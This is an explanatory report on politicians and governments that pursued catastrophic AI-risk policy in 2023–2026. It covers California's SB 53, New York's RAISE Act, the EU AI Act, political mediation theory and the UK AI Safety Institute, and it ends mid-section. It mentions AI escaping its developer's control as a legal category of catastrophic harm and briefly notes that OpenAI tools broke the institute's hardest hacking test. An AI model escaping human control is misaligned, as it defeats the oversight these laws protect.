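# Politicians who championed policy on catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2026

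## What counts as championing AI catastrophic-risk policy

Catastrophic-risk policy for artificial intelligence (AI) means public measures aimed at harms on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems. Governments began to produce such measures in late 2023. Nearly all of them concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a few companies can afford to train. Hundreds of politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have voted for AI laws, but only a few officials were behind the catastrophic-risk measures, and identifying them requires some definitions.

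### How bad is catastrophic?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, defines catastrophic risk unusually precisely. According to the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI model must also have contributed materially in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also wouldn't cover a model that turned down thousands of qualified job applicants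 because of their race, since that is not a single incident of the listed kinds.

The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Another legislature considering the same danger that year chose 50 deaths, so the numbers are probably based more on convention than calculation.

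The European Union's AI Act uses a looser concept, "systemic risk". According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), companies with the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The first two are plainly catastrophic-risk matters, and the other two can be. The Act also covers chatbot labelling, deepfakes and much else, so working on it does not by itself make a politician a champion of catastrophic-risk policy.

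### The AI laws that most politicians prefer

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 made an early distinction between catastrophic risk and other AI problems. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which they signed there, lists fairness, bias, privacy and transparency among the problems that need attention, and calls them all critically important. It discusses frontier models separately, citing their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control.

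Lawmakers have passed far more legislation on other AI issues than on catastrophic risk. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws that US states enacted in the first half of 2026. Fourteen of them dealt with companion chatbots, and the states that passed those were split almost evenly between full Democratic control (six) and full Republican control (eight). In the same months, only Illinois's legislature passed a full frontier-model bill, while Connecticut's adopted one part of the idea, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. The gap is just as wide in Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, passed the House by 409 votes to 2, according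 to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led that bill, but this does not make either of them a champion of catastrophic-risk policy.

Rules on bias are a partial exception to this popularity. Most state AI laws and proposals have dealt with bias, discrimination or consumer decisions, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, so the subject has always had sponsors. But Brennen found that broad anti-discrimination rules had almost completely collapsed by mid-2026, with Colorado's legislators cutting back the law they had passed in 2024. Federal pressure may explain some of the pattern. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and named child safety and data centres among the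 subjects it should leave alone. State legislators pursued these two subjects, though Brennen thinks both would have drawn plenty of bills anyway.

### Champion, supporter, gatekeeper

A champion is an official who writes, sponsors, convenes or negotiates a catastrophic-risk measure and puts political effort into it. For example, State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier-model law.

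A supporter votes for such a measure or speaks up for it, but leaves the work to someone else. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill unanimously on 27 May 2026, so every member who voted was at least a supporter. The vote is weak evidence of how many members would have fought for the bill.

A gatekeeper is an official whose consent the measure needs, such as a governor with a veto or a Speaker who controls what reaches the floor. Governor Hochul was the gatekeeper for the RAISE Act. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she responded to the bill that Gounardes and Bores had got through both chambers with a complete rewrite, which she treated as her best offer. After a stalemate, legislative leaders recovered some of what the bill had lost in the rewrite.

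Following the first definition, this report counts an official as a champion if he or she authored, sponsored, convened or negotiated at least one measure aimed at catastrophic risk, whether or not it passed. Inclusion does not depend on the official's private beliefs about AI. Voting for a measure or adding a name to a colleague's finished bill does not qualify.

This broad rule includes a politician who wrote one bill in 2023 and never returned to the subject, and it counts a prime minister who hosted a summit the same as a legislator who spent three years on a statute. A stricter rule would need a measure of effort that outsiders could check, and there isn't an obvious one.

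The word "negotiated" is also imprecise, because a governor who bargains over a bill awaiting signature is negotiating too. The word is meant for officials whose job is to bring a text to agreement, like the members of the European Parliament who drafted its position on the AI Act, so Hochul counts as a gatekeeper on the RAISE Act. Governor Gavin Newsom of California is harder to classify. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 53 in 2024 but ordered an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and called for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53. The governor's decisive act on each bill, first the veto and then the signature, was a gatekeeper's.

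### Where in the process an official can matter

Sociologists who study protest movements divide the making of a law into four stages: setting the agenda, writing the content, securing passage, and implementation. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) use these stages to study where outsiders have influence (the next section covers their theory of when officials help). The stages work equally well for classifying officials, since executives, legislators, administrators and judges make the decisions at each one.

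Setting the agenda means getting the government to treat a problem as its responsibility. A head of government can do this quickly by calling a summit, but a first-term state legislator can usually do it only by introducing a controversial bill.

Bill authors and parliamentary negotiators contribute by arguing for a law's specific provisions, because its force often depends on details that few voters will ever hear about, such as reporting deadlines. In California, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to tell the authorities, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In New York, it has 72 hours from determining that an incident has happened.

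A law's content can still change after it is passed and signed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. They did, so the final law differs from the bill passed in June. Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

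Agencies do most of the work of implementing a law, and a bill's author often has no formal part in it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects the incident reports, and the Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the legal definition of a frontier model still fits the technology. In Europe, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for advanced models only two years later, on 2 August 2026.

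### What it takes to undo each kind of measure

Amenta and colleagues distinguish one-off symbolic gains from policies that keep providing benefits until somebody acts to stop them. Some policies are harder to stop than others, depending on the instrument used. Of the four main instruments, a declaration is the easiest to undo, followed by an executive order, an agency and a statute.

A declaration is easy to abandon. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union resolved to cooperate on frontier AI risks but accepted no binding duties or penalties, so a government that loses interest can stop taking part.

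A president can revoke an earlier executive order by signing a new one. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these dates, but is mainly about Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Under that order, companies may voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The order relies on existing budgets, and the next president could rescind it too.

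An agency is harder to undo, because it has staff, a budget and working relations with the companies. Ministers find it easier to rename or redirect one than to close it. The British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were both renamed in 2025 and kept operating. An agency set up by a minister's decision has much less protection than one a legislature founded by law.

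A statute is the hardest to undo, since repeal takes a new majority and a new law, but Colorado's retreat on discrimination shows that even a statute is not guaranteed to last. The AI Act's durability has been partly tested. In 2026 EU lawmakers passed an amending package, the AI Omnibus, that postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The consolidated text of July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* suggests that they did not change the provision for classifying models as carrying systemic risk.

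### Compute thresholds, preemption and super PACs

Three pieces of jargon turn up in almost every fight over these measures.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 (ten trillion trillion), while California and New York use 10^26, ten times as many. Lawmakers use these thresholds to regulate only the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers can also estimate the count before training starts. California also considers revenue, reserving the heaviest duties for developers that make more than $500 million a year.

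Computation is only a proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it should. EU law allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new statute and designate a model below it if the model's capabilities are equivalent. California law does not count a model below the threshold as a frontier model, although the legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

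Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which overrides any stricter state laws. Preemption is the main threat to the state statutes, and it tends to be proposed together with something that safety advocates want. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other advocacy groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter asking for a floor instead, arguing that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026). By early December, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress. Hashim,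 Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of them would preempt stronger state laws, which they called a remarkable shift.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertising for or against a legislator, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Champions are more exposed to this spending than supporters because their names are on the bills.

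### Dated skeleton, 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's first frontier-model bill.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, the first of the state frontier laws.
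- 19 December 2025: Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, with amendments to follow in March 2026.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary review of new models.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois frontier law, the first to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain.
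- 2 August 2026: the EU's AI Office begins enforcing the AI Act's rules for advanced models.
- Early December 2026: members of Congress put forward the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills alongside a revised FRONTIER Act, and a White House task force gives frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

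## Political mediation theory and the role of sympathetic officials

Outsiders who want a law to reduce catastrophic AI risk need officials to write, vote for, sign and administer it. Political mediation theory is one of sociologists' main explanations of when officials do these things for groups with little power of their own. According to the theory, no campaigning method works everywhere, and a group's chances depend on whether its methods suit the political conditions it faces, especially whether officials expect to gain something by helping.

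Edwin Amenta, Bruce Carruthers and Yvonne Zylan proposed the political mediation model in a 1992 article on the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression. Amenta has since developed it with various co-authors, often by studying the same pensions again. The theory therefore has one very well-studied case, and the evidence from other cases is more mixed.

### Challengers and their opponents

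In *Democratic States and Social Movements*, Amenta and Young (1999) define challengers as politically disadvantaged groups that act together over a long period to press their claims. These groups rely more on mobilising people than on raising money. Amenta and colleagues exclude business and professional associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association, because ordinary politics already works in their favour. AI safety advocates, many of them professionals at small policy organisations, may not qualify as challengers either.

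A company that is satisfied with current law only has to stop bills, while a challenger usually needs a new law, programme or agency. New policy is easy to stop in the United States. The president and Congress can block each other, and the courts can block both. Congress also divides its work among committees with some independence of their own, and the states have copied most of this design. Amenta and Young concluded that the American system discourages social movements because a bill can fail at so many points. Earlier scholars had called the system open to movements because it gives them many places to apply pressure. Amenta and Young illustrated their argument with cases rather than testing it, and they noted that hardly anyone had compared overall mobilisation across countries.

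Electoral rules affect which officials a challenger needs. Under winner-take-all voting, which both the United States and the United Kingdom use, new parties rarely become established, so challengers try to influence existing parties and individual politicians. In parts of Europe with proportional representation, green parties have joined governing coalitions and acted on their own platforms. An American movement usually has to find an ally already in office or help elect one.

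### From mobilisation to policy

A challenger must first mobilise, which means organising a fairly large number of committed people and making demands that others find plausible. This is necessary, but a movement can't enact anything by itself, and what attracts members can cause trouble later. The Townsend Plan, an organisation named after its proposal, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 by demanding $200 a month for the elderly. Opponents then used the $200 figure to turn the public against the more modest bill the organisation was sponsoring. Its Washington lobbyists were also short of staff, and it failed to present coherent testimony to Congress.

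Next, the mobilisation has to change what officials expect to gain or lose. Elected officials want to keep their seats, though they also care about party principles and personal values, and administrators want support for their agency's mission. Both pay attention to a movement when they think it could help or hurt these goals, for instance by bringing new voters into a coalition or taking some away.

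Officials already sympathetic to the movement then take the steps it can't take itself. A legislator introduces the bill and defends its provisions, or an agency head drafts a proposal and lobbies for it. Amenta and colleagues call this complementary action, and they think challengers will typically need it to win new benefits. If it succeeds, the resulting policy also benefits people who never joined the movement.

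In political mediation theory, politicians who champion catastrophic-risk policy belong at the stage of complementary action. The theory explains well why an official would join them under pressure, but it is less helpful in explaining why a few officials start early, when hardly any voters are asking them to.

It is hard to prove that all this has happened in a particular case. Before crediting a movement, Amenta and colleagues want evidence that the movement changed leaders' plans, the content of proposals, the votes of key representatives, or the speed or manner of implementation. A law passing after a campaign is not enough evidence, because officials may have intended to pass it anyway.

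### How hard a movement has to push

Older research sorted tactics into disruptive ones, such as blockades, and assimilative ones, such as lobbying. Amenta and colleagues instead classify actions by how assertive they are, meaning how strongly they threaten or advance something officials value, usually their jobs. By this measure, a polite, legal campaign to unseat a legislator is more assertive than a sit-in in the legislator's office, and politicians tend to fear it more.

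The amount of assertiveness a group needs depends on whether the elected leaders in power support its cause and whether the relevant bureaucracy does.

| | Bureaucracy supportive and capable | Bureaucracy unsupportive or weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Elected leaders supportive** | Limited or symbolic protest is probably enough | Strong organisation; friendly leaders can take the place of electoral threats |
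| **Elected leaders unsupportive** | Strong organisation; a friendly bureaucracy can take the place of electoral threats | Strong organisation plus assertive action, such as campaigning against opponents |

The two mixed cells come from a formula in *What Drives Progressive Policy?* by Amenta and Elliott (2019). Under this formula, a movement wins policy when it mobilises, democracy faces no serious obstacle, and at least one of three further conditions holds: the movement acts assertively, a friendly party is in power, or the bureaucracy is strong. The obstacles are mass disenfranchisement, as in the American South before 1965, and party machines that run on patronage. The review by Amenta and colleagues can be read more strictly, to mean that a movement has to be more assertive whenever either kind of official support is missing.

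The formula includes mobilisation in every context, so the mild tactics in the top-left cell still have to be used by many people. For the mid-1930s, Amenta and Elliott set the threshold for a mobilised state at 30 Townsend clubs per congressional district. The theory doesn't predict that a dozen experts with a briefing paper will get results, even if everyone in government likes them. Amenta and colleagues also cite the political scientist Theda Skocpol's argument that American groups need members all over the country because Congress represents districts. Newer advocacy groups, with a Washington office and mostly nominal members, often lack that nationwide membership.

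### Five conditions for far-reaching change

A national challenger with far-reaching goals in the United States is likely to need all of the following, according to Amenta and colleagues:

- a favourable partisan context;
- an issue that is already on the agenda;
- a high level of organisation and mobilisation;
- credible claims, directed at both elites and the general public;
- plausible assertive action, such as electoral campaigns that punish opponents and help friends.

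Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, would add favourable public opinion to these conditions. Smaller aims, such as getting an issue on the agenda or improving an existing policy, seem to require fewer of them. A single legislator can help get an issue on the agenda but has little influence over which party is in power.

The advice about elections has the weakest support. Amenta and colleagues concede that scholars have often claimed, but rarely shown, that electoral activity gives movements influence. In 2001, for example, Green and colleagues found that the Christian right's access to the parties' nomination processes explained election results across states better than the movement's support did.

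### What the evidence supports

Most published research fits the general idea of mediation. Amenta and colleagues collected 45 articles, published in five leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, that covered 54 movements or movement organisations. In 50 of the 54 cases, researchers found at least one positive relationship between the movement and a political outcome. In 47 of those 50, the size of the effect varied with some other factor. The most common factor was the partisan context, which mattered in 18 cases. The type of tactics mattered in 11 and the stage of the legislative process in six.

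This is weaker support than it sounds, because almost any interaction counts towards the 47, including many unrelated to friendly officials. An interaction also shows only that a movement did better under some conditions than others, not that it changed anyone's calculations, which is the theory's central claim.

The sample also leans towards very large movements. Labour, black civil rights and feminism account for 24 of the 54 cases, and researchers found weak influence or none in only three of those. In the other 30 cases, they found weak influence or none in 12 and negative influence in one. The odds for a small, new cause are probably closer to those of the second group, or worse.

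In the pension study, *Age for Leisure?*, Amenta, Caren and Olasky (2005) tested the theory more directly. They compared American states in the 1930s and 1940s on Old Age Assistance, then the main public support for the elderly, and analysed a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions. They controlled for public opinion, which sceptics sometimes suspect is the real cause when a movement appears to win. They used statistical models and a method that looks for combinations of conditions, and with both they found that the movement had influenced the outcomes, in line with the mediation arguments.

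Amenta and Elliott later asked which combinations of conditions went with generous pensions in 1936–38. In California, Oregon and the Dakotas, the combination was a large number of Townsend clubs plus Townsend-endorsed members of Congress, even though Democrats were not firmly in control. In Massachusetts, Nevada and New Hampshire, a strong state bureaucracy was enough, without assertive action by the movement. The movement and insider routes each accounted for about half of the states that they could explain, so sympathetic officials sometimes secure generous policies without much outside pressure. But the analysis is fragile, because the 14 states behind these results had 12 different combinations of conditions, most with only one example.

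### Null results and difficult issues

Giugni's results for three other American movements were much less encouraging. Giugni used *New York Times* reports to count protests by the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995, then checked whether policy changed a year later. The measures of policy were environmental and defence spending, nuclear power output and permits for new nuclear plants. Protest alone had no significant effect in the direction the protesters wanted. The only significant result was in the opposite direction, as defence spending tended to rise after peace protests. Protest also didn't change policy indirectly, by first winning over politicians or the public. For all three movements, larger memberships were associated with more supportive statements from politicians, but not with changes in policy.

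Federal environmental spending grew more when ecology protests coincided with public statements of support from political elites (a standardised coefficient of 0.48), and more still when public opinion was also favourable (0.66). Combining protest with the Democrats' share of seats in Congress had no such effect. This is the article's most suggestive finding about champions, because it means politicians who speak up may matter more than the number of seats a friendly party holds. It is only weak evidence, since Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations per test, used no controls, and did not separate the joint effect from the effect of the statements alone.

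Amenta and colleagues list the two articles that looked for interactions and found no significant ones as Giugni's and one by Soule and Olzak (2004) on the states' ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment. But Giugni did find a few, and counts Soule and Olzak among the scholars who argue that a movement's influence depends on its context. Giugni's results are stronger evidence that protest rarely changes policy than that mediation theory is wrong about when it does.

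Amenta and colleagues name four kinds of issue that are hard for any movement to influence: those tied to a country's deepest political divisions, those with a great deal of money or power at stake, military matters, and those on which public opinion is very strong. Movements are more likely to meet powerful opponents on such issues. The peace movement, which had no influence in Giugni's data even with allies and public support, is an obvious example. Frontier AI involves enormous sums of money and has military uses, so it probably belongs to two of these categories.

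### Two climate bills in a friendly state

In *It Happened Behind Closed Doors*, Basseches (2019) followed a coalition of movement organisations as it tried to shape the content of two major climate bills at the same time in a progressive US state. The bills took different paths and had different outcomes. The difference is hard to explain by the state's relatively favourable politics or by who the advocates were, because both bills had these in common.

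From the comparison, Basseches developed the idea of "legislative buffering", an informal kind of political mediation. Earlier studies had paid little attention to such mechanisms, especially when legislators are deciding what a bill will contain. Basseches also found that a movement can face extra obstacles specific to its situation even when the overall context is favorable. Two bills in one state can't establish how common this is, but they show that "supportive" in the grid above is too coarse a label for a whole legislature.

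The Climate Social Science Network (CSSN 2021) found a similar problem in Massachusetts. The vast majority of testimony at the state's legislative hearings favoured climate action, and big energy companies and their trade groups rarely testified against it. Even so, the regulated utilities and their allies were the most successful actors in the state's climate and energy policy, because they had much more success in private than the hearings suggested. Strong support at a hearing is therefore a poor guide to who will control the final text. A bill's author may have to win a second argument over its wording in private, without those supporters' help.

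### What keeps a gain in place

Winning a policy does not guarantee keeping it. Of the 17 states that Amenta and Elliott classed as generous in 1936–38, 11 were still generous in 1947–49. Every combination of conditions that linked early generosity to later generosity included an organised movement that was still active in the state. Amenta and Elliott also expect favourable public opinion and a strong agency to protect a programme, though they are unsure how many of these supports it needs.

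A programme can shrink without anyone voting to cut it. Inflation erodes a pension fixed in dollars, and better training methods similarly weaken a fixed compute threshold. People who receive a benefit may notice and object. Amenta and Elliott cite the failed 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Repeal would have taken health coverage from more than 20 million people. Catastrophic-risk laws have no such defenders, because people can't tell whether a law saved them from an accident.

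### Three predictions

These arguments lead to three predictions about officials who champion catastrophic-risk policy. The first is close to what Amenta and colleagues wrote, but omits their requirement of mass mobilisation. The other two combine several of the arguments above.

1. Mild advocacy suffices where the executive and the bureaucracy are both friendly. Briefings, reports and open letters should be able to produce policy there without a threat to anyone's seat.

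2. A lone legislative ally who faces an unfriendly gatekeeper can win attention or diluted content, but not a strong law. The ally can put the issue on the agenda and write a demanding first draft. The gatekeeper can then block or rewrite it, and has little reason to hold back unless someone makes that politically costly. If a strong bill got past a hostile governor intact, with no electoral pressure behind it, the prediction would be wrong.

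3. Gains last when legislators fix them in a statute and give an agency the job of carrying them out. Declarations and executive orders, being easier to undo, should fade once their backers leave. Even a statute with an agency behind it will be at risk if its organised supporters drift away, as they did in some of the pension states.

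## Rishi Sunak's summit and the UK AI Safety Institute

The United Kingdom in 2023 is a good test of the prediction that mild advocacy is enough when the executive and the bureaucracy are both supportive. Few British voters demanded action on catastrophic AI risk, and Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, passed no law about it. Yet between April and November his government hired a team of AI researchers, hosted an international summit and founded the first state institute for testing frontier models.

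### How extreme risk became the theme

In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI that proposed no new legislation. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, and extreme risks got little attention. On 24 April Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers originally intended it to help Britain build and adopt large AI models as well as make them safe.

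The emphasis changed within weeks. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On a visit to Washington in early June, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The following week he said the three companies had promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

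Also in June, Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had published a long essay that spring about the dangers of a race to "God-like AI". By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government had limited the summit to two dangers: misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control.

Much of the pressure came from people who could talk to the prime minister directly. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a senior official, prepared the summit as Sunak's representatives. The company heads and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving similar warnings in public. Sunak also stood to gain, because Britain was looking for a role in world affairs after leaving the European Union, and no other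 country had taken the lead on AI safety.

Nobody involved organised large numbers of voters or threatened anyone's seat. In political mediation theory, mass mobilisation is supposed to come before a politician takes complementary action, but Sunak acted without it. Amenta and colleagues' prediction therefore survives only in a much altered form, in which a few well-placed advisers filled the role that the theory assigns to a movement.

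### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to pass an AI law, arguing that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to develop that understanding.

Ministers, company executives, academics and a small number of civil society groups met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. China's invitation was the most contentious, and some Conservatives, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, had urged Sunak to withdraw it. China attended and signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States and India.

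On the second day, a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. Leading developers, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, including for risks to national security. The agreement had no deadlines or penalties. Governments also commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI from a panel led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

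The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still its chair. It was set up to evaluate advanced models, research safety and share what it learned. It had no power to demand access to a model or block its release.

The companies' voluntary promise to give the institute access to their models produced some results, but more slowly than the summit had implied. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

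### Too narrow, or too close to industry?

Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and academics signed an open letter to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. They objected that big technology companies had prominent places while the workers and communities most exposed to AI had hardly any. They also argued that speculative dangers were crowding out present ones, such as workers being fired by an algorithm. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it isn't existential for an old man when he loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

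The government replied that other international bodies and British regulators already dealt with bias and privacy, whereas hardly any government employed people who could test a frontier model. A two-day meeting also needed a short agenda if the United States and China were to agree on anything. This is a fairly good answer to the criticism that the summit was too narrow, since almost no politicians were championing work on loss of control in 2023.

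The complaint about closeness to industry is harder to dismiss. Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk on stage, and many journalists found him deferential. The government's dependence on AI companies for access to their models mattered more. Without legal powers, it needed the companies' goodwill to see the models, which gave it a standing reason not to annoy them.

### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi

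The theme began to broaden before Sunak left office. The next summit, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. It still made good progress on safety. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish frameworks explaining when they would judge a model too dangerous to develop or release. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

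France dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 meeting and called it the AI Action Summit. The meeting dealt mostly with investment, jobs and public-interest uses of AI, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and wider access to the technology.

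Sunak's departure was probably not the main reason the Bletchley declaration faded, although it can look that way. The host chooses a summit's theme, and each new host had its own priorities. The work from Bletchley that lasted had staff and a timetable. Bengio's panel, for example, was still publishing its report in 2026.

### The institute under Labour

Sunak lost the general election of 4 July 2024 and later took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. The new Labour government kept the institute, which it could have closed without a vote because no statute protected it.

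In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, science secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. Many people saw the change as a gesture to the Trump administration, and it may have been. It did little harm to catastrophic-risk policy, because the institute went on studying biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

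By October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Narayan also said ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, which implies that this access was not guaranteed. By then, two OpenAI tools had broken the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

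The institute had also become influential inside government. De Zoete, Sunak's former adviser, now runs it with Nate Burnikell. On 29 November 2026 the two directors briefed the new Labour prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs, including a warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors added that they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

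The latest Budget provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The £500 million has to pay for the institute, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the government gave no separate figure for the institute.

The institute has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties without a statute, which counts against the prediction that gains need one to last. Its expertise seems to have protected it instead. Burnham credited Sunak with founding "a global asset", and few prime ministers praise a defeated opponent's project unless they find it useful. But the institute can still only advise. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation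 does not guarantee the institute access to new models or reports of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees.

### Labour's missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, but announced no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and the institute independent of ministers.

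The bill would have been short, with a clear purpose, and the companies had already accepted most of its substance. Donald Trump then returned to the White House, and British ministers became wary of anything his administration might see as an attack on American firms. The plan also became entangled in a long dispute over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. By mid-2025, Kyle was talking about producing a broader bill later. Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025 and did not produce one either.

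After Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026, the brief was split. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, runs a department that also covers science and innovation. Narayan, previously a junior minister under Kendall, became AI minister at the Cabinet Office. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took AI's risks seriously.

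Narayan's position on a law changed during the autumn. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to assure a committee chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that, at Labour's conference around the same time, he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

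The copyright half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training. The infrastructure half may be true for now, but it doesn't protect against models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain. By the October speech, the position had become "We will legislate wherever necessary."

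### Backbenchers and peers

Pressure for a law has come mainly from Parliament, with help from the campaign group ControlAI. Since November 2024, ControlAI has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. Signatories of its *Campaign Statement* agree that such systems would compromise national and global security, and call on the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. They include Viscount Camrose, an AI minister under Sunak.

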